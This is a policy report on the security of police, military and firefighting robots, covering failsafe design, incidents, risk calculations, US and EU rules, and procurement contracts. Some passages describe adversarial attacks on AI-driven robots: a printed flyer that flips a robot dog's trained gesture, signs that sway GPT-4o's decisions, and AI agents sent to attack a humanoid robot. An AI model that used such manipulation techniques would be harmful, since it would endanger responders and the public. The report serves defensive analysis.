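The flooding experiments show how easily an attacker can trigger a stop. The robot was programmed to halt when it lost contact and move again when contact returned, so the flood made it stop repeatedly without the attacker sending any false commands. *Behaviour based Anomaly Detection* (2016) notes that the resulting vibration can help reveal the attack, but the robot still can't do its job while it keeps stopping.

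A longer wait before stopping would avoid some of these halts, but the robot would keep moving without supervision. At 1 meter per second, a two-second wait adds 2 meters of travel.

Handing control back to the operator, which seems the most cautious choice, relies on a link that the attacker may be jamming and on a person who may have only seconds to understand what went wrong. Sabouri reports that legged robots demand much more of an operator's attention than wheeled ones, so a sudden handover on a staircase could cause a fall.

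Designers can reduce these problems by choosing a response for each function and each stage of the mission. A hose robot can stop its wheels while its water keeps flowing. A bomb disposal robot that loses contact might stop if it is near the device, but back out the way it came if it is still far away. Fisher and colleagues describe a simple version that HACMS researchers built into their quadcopter, which detected a flood of messages and responded in a way that depended on the mission.

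Suppose a search robot loses contact halfway up a stairwell. It could slow down and try a second radio for three seconds. If that failed, it could climb to the next landing, move against the wall and lie down with its lights on. An attacker with a jammer could still end the search, but could not use the robot to block the stairs.

For that response, the safe controller has to climb stairs, recognize a landing and find space beside the wall, using sensors that an intruder may have compromised. It is therefore harder to verify than a controller that only stops the robot, and it has more flaws for an attacker to find. The case for containment is strongest where the robot can stop safely, such as in an empty corridor, but it is weakest in the rescues and battles where people most need the robot to keep working.

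Makers can measure how well a fallback works before anyone depends on it. Feng and colleagues suggest recording how quickly hardware safeguards respond, how often a robot recovers after testers introduce a fault, and how long recovery takes. A fire department could ask for these figures from a test in which the robot climbs a real staircase and testers switch off its radio link halfway up.

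## What compromise has done and could do to people, infrastructure and missions

Interference with robots in service has so far damaged property, destroyed equipment and interrupted missions. None of the incidents, advisories and experiments described above includes a confirmed injury from a hacked police, military or fire robot. Demonstrations show that an intruder could cause such an injury, but estimates of how often that would happen are mostly inferred.

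### What has happened in the field

Most field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones hit a Latvian oil depot, and they count as compromised robots if false signals sent them there. An attack on Quantum Systems' update server led the German armed forces to ground a fleet, and an attack on Russian drone firmware interrupted work to modify new drones. The accounts of these events mention no injuries.

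This is weak evidence that nobody has been hurt. Armies have good reasons to hide a successful attack on their equipment, and a crashed drone may leave little for investigators to examine. AI makes the problem worse because, as Sheh and colleagues point out, malicious activity is harder to recognize in a system that already behaves in ways nobody can explain. People who get used to such behavior also tolerate it elsewhere, so an insider could deflect questions about an attack by blaming the AI.

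If a police robot seriously injured someone in a large city, the injury would be harder to hide, because there would probably be witnesses, video and a lawsuit. But investigators might still record it as a malfunction.

### A drone collision near Los Angeles

Even without an attack, a small drone can damage a firefighting plane. On January 9, 2025, while flight restrictions were in force, Peter Akemann launched a private drone from a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 meters and lost sight of it, and it hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* reports that the impact left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 centimeters) in the left wing. The two crew members landed the plane, and maintenance staff then found the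 damage. Repairs cost at least $65,169.

The drone collision harmed the firefighting more by interrupting it than by making a hole in the Super Scooper. The plane was out of action for about five days, according to The Spokesman-Review. Flying's *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty* reports that the collision temporarily stopped all aerial firefighting at the Palisades Fire. A judge later sentenced the drone's pilot, Akemann, to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025).

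Most of the energy in such a collision comes from the plane's speed. If a plane flying at 60 meters per second hits a hovering 1-kilogram drone, the impact energy is about 1,800 joules, eight times that of the 50-kilogram walking robot at 3 meters per second. A compromised drone could do the same damage as one flown by a careless pilot. It could also stop firefighting flights without hitting anything, because commanders may order aircraft out of the area until they know where the drone is.

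### What demonstrations can establish

Demonstrations on real robots are better evidence than a flaw found only in code, because they show that an outsider's commands or messages can change what the machine does. They can also reveal risks that the owners missed. When DeMarinis and colleagues searched the internet for exposed robots in 2018, they found two of their own, a drone and a two-armed research robot called Baxter. They had not meant to put them online, and both could have hurt someone.

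iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實* (June 2026) described a demonstration by VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting gesture when it saw a boxer. When they held a printed flyer with words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the robot switched to the fighting gesture. Because VicOne had trained the model itself for a stage demonstration, the result does not show how a commercial robot would respond.

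Researchers have also built working ransomware for an industrial robot arm. But demonstrations like these leave out most of what determines whether someone gets hurt. The chance of harm on one mission is

*A* × *S* × *E* × *H*,

where

- *A* is the chance that someone attacks the robot
- *S* is the chance that the attack succeeds
- *E* is the chance that a person is then within the robot's reach or relying on it
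- *H* is the chance that this person comes to harm.

Demonstrations measure *S*, usually under conditions that favor the attacker. In one such demonstration, printed signs changed GPT-4o's decisions about nine times out of ten. Exercises and engineering calculations can give rough estimates of *E* and *H*. Only field records could provide *A*, and they are too sparse. They may also be out of date if, as IOActive (2026) argues, the need for specialist knowledge is no longer a barrier to attackers.

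### The database of robot flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community's database lists flaws rather than attacks. In about 79 percent of the assessed records, attackers could exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby.

The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 records specific to robots, or about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Makers may have fixed some of the other 128 robot flaws without announcing it, but an owner who cannot confirm a fix has to treat the flaw as open.

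The group also judged that 81 of the robot records, or 32 percent, could seriously affect physical safety. It stressed that this was its own analysis and that the 81 were not proven attacks. The published totals do not show how many of these flaws lack a confirmed fix. If they were fixed as often as the others, the number would be about 41.

The group's independence is also open to question. VicOne helped build the database, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* called the community "vendor-neutral" and said the company would support it at the 2026 DEF CON conference. VicOne benefits when buyers worry about robot security, so it would help if safety engineers with no ties to the company also rated the 255 records.

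GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* describes an older flaw in a mobile robot whose safety controller still had its default password. An intruder could replace the controller's program and disable the emergency stop that should trigger when something gets too close. The robot would keep navigating normally, so the owner might not notice until it hit someone.

### Three missions compared

A flaw's effect depends on what the robot is doing when someone exploits it. The table compares four kinds of harm in three missions. All of its entries are inferences, because no published case covers a compromised robot in any of these missions.

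| | Bomb disposal or armed standoff | Drone sent ahead of responders | Robot in a burning building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong movement | The arm disturbs the bomb, or the robot drives at a hostage | The drone falls on someone or hits a helicopter | The robot crushes a firefighter or blocks the exit |
| False information | Old video hides a gunman | The crew goes to the wrong address | The crew enters a room that is about to ignite |
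| Loss of service | A technician approaches the bomb on foot | Officers arrive without an advance view | The crew loses its water |
| Intrusion into the wider network | The suspect's helpers learn the police plan | Dispatchers lose their computers | The commander loses the map of the crews |

#### A bomb or an armed standoff

Loss of service is probably the most likely problem with a bomb disposal robot, because thick walls can cause it as easily as a jammer can. The American team described earlier lost contact with its robot in Afghanistan without any attack.

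A wrong movement is less likely but could set off the bomb if the robot's arm is already touching it. The technicians are usually far away by then, so the people in most danger would be those who could not leave, such as patients in a nearby hospital ward.

In a standoff, false information is more dangerous because officers decide where to walk based on what the robot shows them. An intruder who controlled the robot's loudspeaker could also pose as the police negotiator and threaten the hostage-taker. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the attack on the Unitree G1 gave the attacker control of the computer that runs its speakers, cameras and movement.

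An attacker may be able to end a mission by delaying a robot's video, without altering the picture. Researchers have steered a four-legged bomb disposal robot with a virtual reality headset. Sabouri explains that the picture in a headset has to follow the operator's head within 20 milliseconds to avoid causing nausea. A slightly sick operator might still manage a wheeled robot but could make a legged one fall on difficult ground.

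Intrusion into the wider network matters least here if the robot has its own radio and a separate console. But many commanders want to watch from headquarters, and the connection they use may give an intruder a way in.

#### A drone connected to dispatch

The greatest danger for a drone sent ahead of responders is probably its connection to dispatch. Suppose a center handles 1,000 emergency calls a day and sends drones to 20 of them. An intruder who controls only the drones can affect those 20 calls, but one who uses a drone to reach the dispatch computers can delay all 1,000, including heart attack calls that no drone would have attended. Sheh and colleagues note that a drone may connect to several dispatch systems, each of which may connect to networks that serve other emergency services.

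Sheh and colleagues warn that false satellite signals could cause the agency's system to record the drone's data as coming from the wrong place. A crew might then go to the wrong street, and the error would stay in the records after the drone had landed.

People can also falsify map data without hacking. In 2020, an artist slowly pulled a wagon of 99 phones across a bridge, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Sheh and colleagues point out that an attacker could use fake jams to keep vehicles out of an area. A dispatcher who compared the map with a drone's live video might notice the trick, but only if the video was genuine.

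A drone that moves wrongly is most dangerous near other aircraft. Many drones receive ADS-B, the radio messages aircraft use to announce their positions. A drone that received false messages, or none, might not avoid a police helicopter. Even a small drone can put an aircraft out of service, as the Los Angeles collision showed.

If the drone doesn't arrive, officers lose their advance view of the scene. At a shooting, that could lead to a death, but it makes little difference on the many calls where they would have gone in anyway.

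#### A robot in a burning building

Firefighting robots are often much heavier than the walking robots that police use. Ukraine's 1.3-ton Zmiy would have 650 joules of kinetic energy at only 1 meter per second, nearly three times as much as the 50-kilogram robot at 3 meters per second. A limiter would have to hold the Zmiy to about 0.2 meters per second to keep it below 25 joules, the lighter robot's energy at 1 meter per second. Even then, its motors could crush someone against a wall, because the force they apply does not depend on how fast the robot was moving.

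A firefighting robot's water jet can also be dangerous. The Thermite robot in Los Angeles can pump about 158 kilograms of water a second. At an assumed nozzle speed of 30 meters per second, water hitting a flat surface head-on would push on it with a force of about 4,750 newtons, roughly the weight of 480 kilograms. A safety monitor that checked only the robot's tracks would not stop an intruder from turning the nozzle toward a crew.

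False information and loss of water are probably more serious threats, because a crew inside may have no other way to check the conditions ahead. If the robot's temperature reading is falsely low, firefighters may enter a room shortly before flashover, when almost everything in it catches fire at once. Heat and smoke can cause the same failures, so a crew cannot quickly recognize an attack. In both cases, the crew's safest response is to leave while it still has water from another hose.

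Harm can also continue after the attack. A department may have to replace a robot's computer or erase its software, and Sheh and colleagues warn that the robot can then lose adjustments it learned as its parts aged. It may behave unexpectedly until it relearns them, particularly near its mechanical limits, which a routine test after the repair may not reach. The department should therefore test the robot under a full load before sending it back into a fire.

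### Armed police robots

Any wrong command is far more dangerous when a robot carries explosives. In 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot. They used it to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine other people (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). There was no sign that anyone had hacked the robot, and the police intended the result.

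In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. The vote followed a new California law requiring police to list their military-style equipment and seek approval to use it. It revived an ethical debate about using robots to kill suspects, and the board reversed its decision the following week. Har and Lauer reported that experts considered such uses rare.

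The security of an armed robot depends heavily on how the firing command reaches the explosive. If the command passes through the same computer that drives the robot, an intruder who takes over that computer may be able to fire. A separate firing circuit with its own transmitter and a physical key would prevent this, much as a hard-wired stop works without the main computer. The separate circuit would not help if the intruder used false video to convince an officer to fire at the wrong person, or drove the robot toward other people before the officer fired.

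A city could avoid these risks by banning armed robots, but the decision is harder for an army that uses them to keep its soldiers away from enemy fire.

### When a robot saves more lives than it costs

Whether a robot is worth its security risk depends on how much danger it removes and how deadly a compromise would be. Let *b* be the risk of death that the robot removes on each mission, *h* the chance that a compromise kills someone, and *p* the share of missions in which the robot is compromised. In the formula above, *p* corresponds to *A* × *S* and *h* to *E* × *H*. The robot saves more lives than it costs as long as

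*p* × *h* < *b*, or *p* < *b*/*h*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the robot removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and that a compromise kills someone 1 time in 100. The break-even point is then

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100, or 1 percent of missions.

The table shows the expected results over 100,000 missions with these invented numbers.

| Share of missions compromised | Deaths prevented | Deaths from compromise | Net result |
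|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 lives saved |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 9 lives saved |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 40 lives lost |

The break-even point varies widely with the mission. On a routine patrol that removes only a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, it falls to 0.01 percent. For an armed robot that would kill someone in 1 of every 5 compromises, it is 0.05 percent. A speed limiter that halved the chance of death would raise the break-even point from 1 to 2 percent, even if it kept no intruders out.

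The same method can test whether a security measure saves more lives than it loses. Suppose a strict login procedure makes the robot unavailable on 2 percent of missions. Over 100,000 missions, that would cause about 0.2 additional deaths. The procedure is worthwhile if it lowers the share of compromised missions by more than 0.02 percentage points, for example from 0.05 to 0.02 percent. Commanders are right to consider the harm a security measure can do, but in this example a fairly small reduction in attacks would outweigh it.

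A department could use its own records to judge whether its compromise rate is below the break-even point. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 missions without a compromise would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that the rate was lower. This reasoning assumes that the department notices every compromise and that missions are independent.

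### Why a fleet-wide attack breaks the average

One flaw can affect thousands of robots at once, so the risks to their missions are not independent. In a recent household example, a researcher bought two Shark robot vacuums and used a digital certificate from one to control the other through the cloud service of their maker, SharkNinja. During 24 hours in one region of that service, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Because the affected machines were all exposed through the same cloud service, SharkNinja was able to protect them with one repair to its own servers in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

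Suppose a national fleet of rescue robots runs 100,000 missions a year, or about 274 a day. Each mission removes the same 1 in 10,000 risk as before, so the fleet saves about 100 lives in ten years. Once in those ten years, an attacker uses a shared flaw to control every robot for a week. That compromises about 1,918 missions, or 0.19 percent of the decade's million missions, well below the 1 percent break-even point.

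If 1 in 100 compromises still led to a death, the attack would cause about 19 deaths and the fleet would remain worthwhile. But that rate came from isolated attacks, in which a crew could switch to a spare robot or borrow one from a neighboring department. During a fleet-wide attack, the spares and the neighbors' robots would be compromised too. If 1 in 10 compromises led to a death, about 192 people would die in one week, and the robots would have led to more deaths than they prevented in ten years.

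Past missions would have given little warning of such an attack. If it had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, a fleet would have a 90 percent chance of getting through any one year without it. A department whose robots had completed 100,000 uneventful missions in a year might feel certain that they were secure, but it would have observed only one year without such an attack.

These numbers also support grounding a fleet that an attacker may control, although Sheh and colleagues do not consider grounding a viable way to control the risk from a shared AI driver. Keeping every robot in the garage for a week would lead to about 0.19 deaths, compared with 19 or more if an attacker had control. Grounding would therefore be the better choice if the chance that an attacker controlled the whole fleet rose above 1 percent. The German armed forces made a similar choice after the Quantum Systems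 attack.

Buying two unrelated kinds of robot would keep part of the fleet working, but the department would have to train crews on both and install two sets of updates. A smaller department may be able to afford only one kind. Its crews would need to keep practicing without the robot, because they might have to work that way at an hour's notice.

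## Should buyers judge a robot by its maker or by tests?

Buyers should consider both the maker and test results, because each method misses something. A test can find a maker's mistakes, but it cannot show what the maker will put in next year's update. A trusted maker can still sell a robot with serious flaws. US restrictions now depend mainly on where a robot comes from, while European law regulates how its maker secures it. Several of these rules exempt military or police robots.

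### From one company to all foreign robots

In the May 2025 letter about Unitree, members of the House Select Committee on China called for the Defense Department to list Unitree as a Chinese military company, the Commerce Department to restrict exports to it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to put it on the Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. Every member of the committee signed the letter, according to the committee's *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025).

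Apart from the remote access service, most of the letter's evidence concerned Unitree's ties to the Chinese state. The House Select Committee on China wrote that a Unitree robot carrying a rifle had appeared in a 2024 exercise by Chinese and Cambodian forces, and that the company had sold robots to two Chinese universities known for weapons research. These ties are a reason to expect Unitree would obey a government order to misuse its robots, but they do not show that it has received one.

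The Pentagon listed Unitree in June 2026, as Fiorillo told Congress that month. The listing limits Pentagon contracts but does not stop a police department from buying a Unitree robot. On July 28, the FCC went further than the letter had asked by barring new models of mobile robots from every foreign country.

Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get it. A fact sheet, FCC (2026), explains that the commission cannot add equipment to the list on its own and was acting on a finding by national security agencies. The agencies warned that hostile actors could watch Americans through foreign robots or "remotely commandeer the robots".

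They also cited an incident in which someone gained remote access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). If the intruder was an outsider, the incident is evidence of poor security, which a test could have found, rather than sabotage by the maker.

The ban covers most connected ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and can sense their surroundings. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) lists fixed robot arms and connected road vehicles among the exclusions. A new French hose robot would therefore probably need an exemption before a US fire department could buy it, although nobody has accused its maker of serving a hostile government.

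The FCC added foreign drones to the list as their own entry in December 2025, according to its official notice, FCC (2026). The notice exempts drones on a Pentagon-approved list and drones that meet a US-content standard, both until January 1, 2028. The FCC has also proposed ending imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved, according to Pillsbury.

| Measure | What it covers | Whom it restricts | Status |
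|---|---|---|---|
| FCC drone entry | New models of foreign-made drones and critical parts | Makers and sellers | In force since December 2025 |
| FCC robot entry | New models of foreign-made mobile ground robots | Makers and sellers, but not sales to federal agencies | In force since July 2026 |
| Defense bill, Section 163 | Humanoids linked to foreign adversaries | The Pentagon | In the version the House passed |
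| American Security Robotics Act | Ground robots from companies tied to countries such as China and Russia | Federal agencies and anyone spending federal money on such robots | Introduced in March and April 2026 |

Section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating the humanoids it covers. Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, noted that the House had left out a proposal that could have ended commercial sales of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs. Five days later, the FCC restricted new models of both without a new law. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the defense bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

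The American Security Robotics Act would affect local responders more directly. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries*, 2026). The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*, 2026) would ban spending federal grant money on buying or running a covered robot, starting one year after the bill became law. A police department that bought a Chinese robot dog with its own money could keep it but could not use a federal grant to pay for repairs.

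### What the FCC ban leaves in place

The FCC's ban does not affect robots that people already own or models the FCC has already approved. Unitree said in a document for investors that its main current products could stay on sale but that future models might not reach the US market, according to Ma's *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the Chinese government accused the United States of protectionism.

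As a result, a US police department can still buy an older Unitree model with a long record of security flaws but may be unable to buy a redesigned model that fixes them.

The ban could also cut off repairs to robots already in use. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a waiver allows certain software and firmware changes to approved foreign models. The waiver ends on January 1, 2029, according to the testing company Nemko. If the FCC does not extend it, a robot bought in 2026 could stop receiving security fixes after little more than two years. A maker that replaces an important chip may also need a new approval, even if the new chip is more secure.

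### Who benefits from the restrictions

Boston Dynamics had asked Congress for help four weeks before the FCC acted. In his testimony, Fiorillo asked for restrictions on high-risk foreign technology, tax breaks for robots made in the United States, and more government purchases. He warned that a compromised robot could report a normal temperature in an energy plant while a critical part overheated. As a competitor's lawyer, Fiorillo has an interest in raising this danger, but it is real and applies to American robots too.

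He also named five US police and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs, in California, Maryland, Kansas, Washington and Florida. The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree is Selling Robots Across America* reported that police departments were among Unitree's growing number of US customers. This suggests real demand, probably because the robots are much cheaper than Spot.

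Fiorillo called the Chinese robots in research laboratories less reliable and less safe than Spot, without citing test results. Independent tests of stopping, balance and security on both would be more useful to a police buyer than either company's opinion.

Some supporters of the ban say it also serves US industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* described it as primarily a security measure that also creates "a protected commercial market". Protection might keep US makers in business and give future buyers an alternative to Chinese robots. But it does not make any US robot harder to hack, and makers with fewer competitors may feel less pressure to fix flaws.

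### What each method misses

A buyer who looks only at the maker can miss ordinary security mistakes. Ghost Robotics is a US company with military customers, yet researchers found that its Vision 60 robot accepted commands without authentication.

The buyer may also be wrong about who made the robot. Fiorillo pointed out that some US companies, including the seller of the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, sell Unitree robots under their own brands. Even a robot built in a US factory may contain a foreign radio module.

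A simple calculation shows how easily a test can miss something that a maker has hidden on purpose. Suppose a robot contains a secret function that responds only to one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester who tried a billion every second for a year would have a chance of finding the right one of about

(3.2 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.2 percent.

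Reading the source code is a better way to look for such a function, if the maker provides the code and the reviewers can confirm that the robot runs the same version. But robots often contain parts from other suppliers, and the maker may not have the code for those.

A buyer can reduce the risk from later updates if the robot accepts only those signed by both the maker and either the buyer or a testing center the buyer trusts. The maker then cannot change the robot's software alone. The second signature is useful only if someone tests the update before signing it, and it does not remove a hidden function that was in the robot from the start.

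Some US rules already combine the two methods. Makers that ask the Pentagon to exempt a foreign robot from the FCC's ban have to disclose their investors and supply chain, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. They will probably also have to submit technical and cybersecurity information, according to Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements*.

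The American Security Robotics Act has a similar exemption. Four federal departments could use a covered robot in the national interest if the robot could no longer exchange data with its foreign maker and posed no cybersecurity risk to national security. The head of the department would decide whether the robot met the second condition. Testing could never confirm that a robot poses no risk, so in practice the department would have to decide how much risk it could accept.

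### What replacing drones cost Florida

A supplier ban can be expensive for responders, as Florida's was for agencies that used drones. A 2021 state law limited public agencies to drones from approved manufacturers, and in April 2023 agencies had to ground the rest. The list left out DJI, the Chinese company whose drones many police and fire departments used.

A widely quoted estimate put the value of the grounded drones at about $200 million. The state set aside $25 million, about one-eighth of that, to help agencies replace them. If approved drones cost twice as much as the ones they replaced, the money would cover replacements for only about one in 16 of the grounded drones.

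Reliability was another problem. An Orlando police sergeant told state senators that the department had seen no failures among its DJI drones in five years, but five among approved drones in 18 months. Without the number of flights, we can't calculate a failure rate for either group. The counts still suggest that a drone from an approved country can be more likely to fail in the air than a DJI drone, which is a safety problem even if its data is better protected.

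Agencies that took the grants had to hand over their old drones, which the state sent to a university cybersecurity center for study. Testing the drones before the ban could have shown whether some were safe enough to keep for low-risk work, such as mapping a burned field, while agencies saved for replacements.

The state rule also covered only aircraft. Florida barred Chinese drones, but Port St. Lucie's police department, one of the five agencies on Fiorillo's list, could still adopt a Chinese robot dog. A robot dog inside a police station can record at least as much as a drone above it.

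The FCC's approach is cheaper for responders because they can keep the equipment they own, but it leaves any existing danger in place for years. A department could compromise by first replacing the drones that connect to dispatch. It could disconnect its other old drones from the maker's servers and keep using them for searches in open country.

### What laws and standards require

Several rules now treat a deliberate attack as a cause of physical harm, as the integration view recommends. However, they cover different robots.

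| Rule | Military robots | Police robots | Fire robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Covers weapons with autonomous functions, but not unarmed robots | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Exempts machines specially designed for military use | Exempts machines specially designed for police use | Applies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exempts products made only for defense or national security | Usually applies | Applies |
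| ISO 10218:2025 | Excludes them | Excludes them | Covers industrial robots, so it is useful only as a guide |
| NIST frameworks | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

#### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version lists cyberattacks, supply chain interference, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, along with human error and software faults. Developers must reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target.

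The directive also requires that, when communication fails, a weapon meant to attack only targets chosen by an operator does not start choosing its own. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon still behaves safely.

These rules don't cover unarmed supply vehicles or bomb disposal robots, although a compromised one could crush a soldier. They also don't cover police robots that carry explosives, because the directive applies only to the Defense Department.

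#### European machinery and software

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. Under its clause on "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine must not create a dangerous situation. Makers must protect the software and data that keep the machine safe against both accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running and keep evidence of any interference with that software.

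That evidence would have helped the German armed forces after the attack on Quantum Systems, but the regulation would not have required it. The regulation exempts machines designed for military use and leaves aircraft to other rules. It should still cover a Spot that police buy off the shelf, because Boston Dynamics did not design the robot specially for them.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU. It became law in December 2024, but most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, makers have to assess security risks, fix flaws without delay and normally support a product for at least five years. Where technically possible, they must send security fixes separately from new features, which would spare fire departments some of the repeat safety tests described earlier.

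Since September 11, 2026, a maker that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product has had to alert the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. The rule covers products already on the market, so it should give European responders earlier warnings about robots they own.

The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption for defense and national security is narrower than the Machinery Regulation's exemption for police machines. The Act would normally cover a hose robot or an ordinary police drone, but it would not cover a robot made only for an army. Soldiers using such a robot depend on whatever security requirements their government wrote into the contract.

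#### Standards and voluntary frameworks

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard excludes military and law enforcement uses, and it assumes a workplace where the employer can train people and control who comes near the robot, which police can't do in a stranger's hallway. A buyer can still use its methods for assessing hazards and checking a stop function.

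NIST offers two voluntary frameworks. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 organizes cybersecurity work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its AI Risk Management Framework uses four: govern, map, measure and manage. Sheh and colleagues apply both to public safety drones. Neither framework certifies products. A department that follows them can still buy an insecure drone, but it should know who is responsible for the risk.

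Sheh and colleagues warn that outside highly integrated sectors such as defense, the information a buyer needs often never reaches the user from the developer. They also show why a seller's description can mislead. Some sellers borrow the "levels of autonomy" that engineers use for cars, in which level 5 means no driver has to be present or on call. "Level 5" is generally meaningless for a drone unless the seller also specifies the task and surroundings. For example, a drone that can inspect a roof on its own in daylight may be unable to search a smoky stairwell.

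### Does a certificate still mean anything?

In his paper on one-time certificates, mentioned earlier, Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents have undermined four assumptions behind the Cyber Resilience Act:

1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. The flaws known when a product goes on sale are close to all that anyone could find soon afterward.
3. Attacks are rare enough to notice one at a time.
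4. Makers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

He thinks the law can still work if the first assumption fails, because makers can decide which flaws to fix first and document their reasons, but not if the other three do. Under the act, a maker has to repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the product. A new AI agent that can break into the product doesn't count as such a change, so the certificate stays valid.

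A simple model shows how quickly a clean result can go out of date. If people find new exploitable flaws at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance that nobody has found one *t* years after the assessment is

*e*^(−*λt*).

At four new flaws a year, the chance that no one has found one within 90 days of the test is about 37 percent. At 20 a year, it is about 0.7 percent, so a buyer reading a three-month-old certificate would be almost certain that someone has found a new flaw since the test.

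Mayoral-Vilches wants AI agents to keep testing products under human supervision. As evidence, he reports tests in which an AI agent attacked a Unitree G1 and a robotic lawnmower. Without protection, the attacker completed 79 percent of its objectives on the G1 and 75 percent on the mower. With a defensive system from his employer, Alias Robotics, the figures fell to 14 and 8 percent, and the attacker never gained control of safety functions.

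The paper describes that system's response times as illustrative, and its broader evidence is more mixed. In 23 contests between AI agents, defenders patched 54.3 percent of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. When the defenders also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, as they would on a rescue robot, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. The paper also acknowledges that a defensive agent gives attackers one more program to target.

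The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to test regularly and handle flaws throughout the support period. Regulators could specify how often makers must test, and buyers can set this in a contract before regulators act. Testers should use a spare robot or an accurate copy of its software, because an aggressive test on a robot in service could stop it during a rescue.

Some certificates go out of date faster than others. A certificate stating that a robot has no known exploitable flaws may be out of date within days, while one stating that its stop button cuts the motor power without using software stays true until someone changes the circuit. Buyers can give more weight to certificates for physical limits and separate safety circuits, and ask for recent test results on everything that depends on software.

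### What to put in a contract

A fire or police department can require much of this before any law does. Each promise should come with a check that the department, or a tester it hires, can carry out before paying in full.

| What the seller agrees to do | How the department can check |
|---|---|
| Name the real maker and the suppliers of the main software, radio parts and AI models | Compare the list with the robot's approval documents and an independent inspection |
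| Fix serious flaws within a set number of days until the planned retirement date | Ask for the dates on which the maker learned of past flaws and fixed them |
| Report a known attack on the same model within 24 hours | Call the maker's emergency contact at night during a drill |
| Let the department test each update and choose when to install it | Install one during the trial, then return to the old version |
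| Keep essential functions working without the maker's servers | Block the connection and run a full exercise |
| Provide a stop that works even if an intruder controls the main computer | Have a tester make the computer ignore stop commands, then measure the stopping distance |
| Allow independent security tests, with publication after an agreed delay | Ask for earlier test reports and for proof that the maker fixed what they found |
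| Keep a protected record of commands, updates and stops | Ask for the record after an exercise and compare it with video |

A department could hold the maker to its promises by withholding part of the price until the robot passes the tests, and part of each year's support fee until the maker has met its deadlines for fixes. It should also settle who pays if a later law forces it to stop using the robot. A $100,000 robot that loses value evenly over a planned life of seven years is still worth about $57,000 after three. Leasing the robot, or agreeing on a refund in advance, would move some of that risk to the seller.

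Contract terms offer little protection if a government can order the maker to break them. A buyer of such a maker's robot should rely on protections it can enforce technically, such as blocking servers and requiring a second signature on updates. If the seller refuses these, the buyer has a good reason to choose another robot, even one that costs more or does less.

A small fire department may not be able to afford a security tester or persuade a large maker to change its terms. Several departments could buy through one state or regional contract, share the cost of testing one robot model and receive the same fixes. A flaw in that model would affect all of them, so at least one neighboring department should keep a different kind of robot for emergencies.
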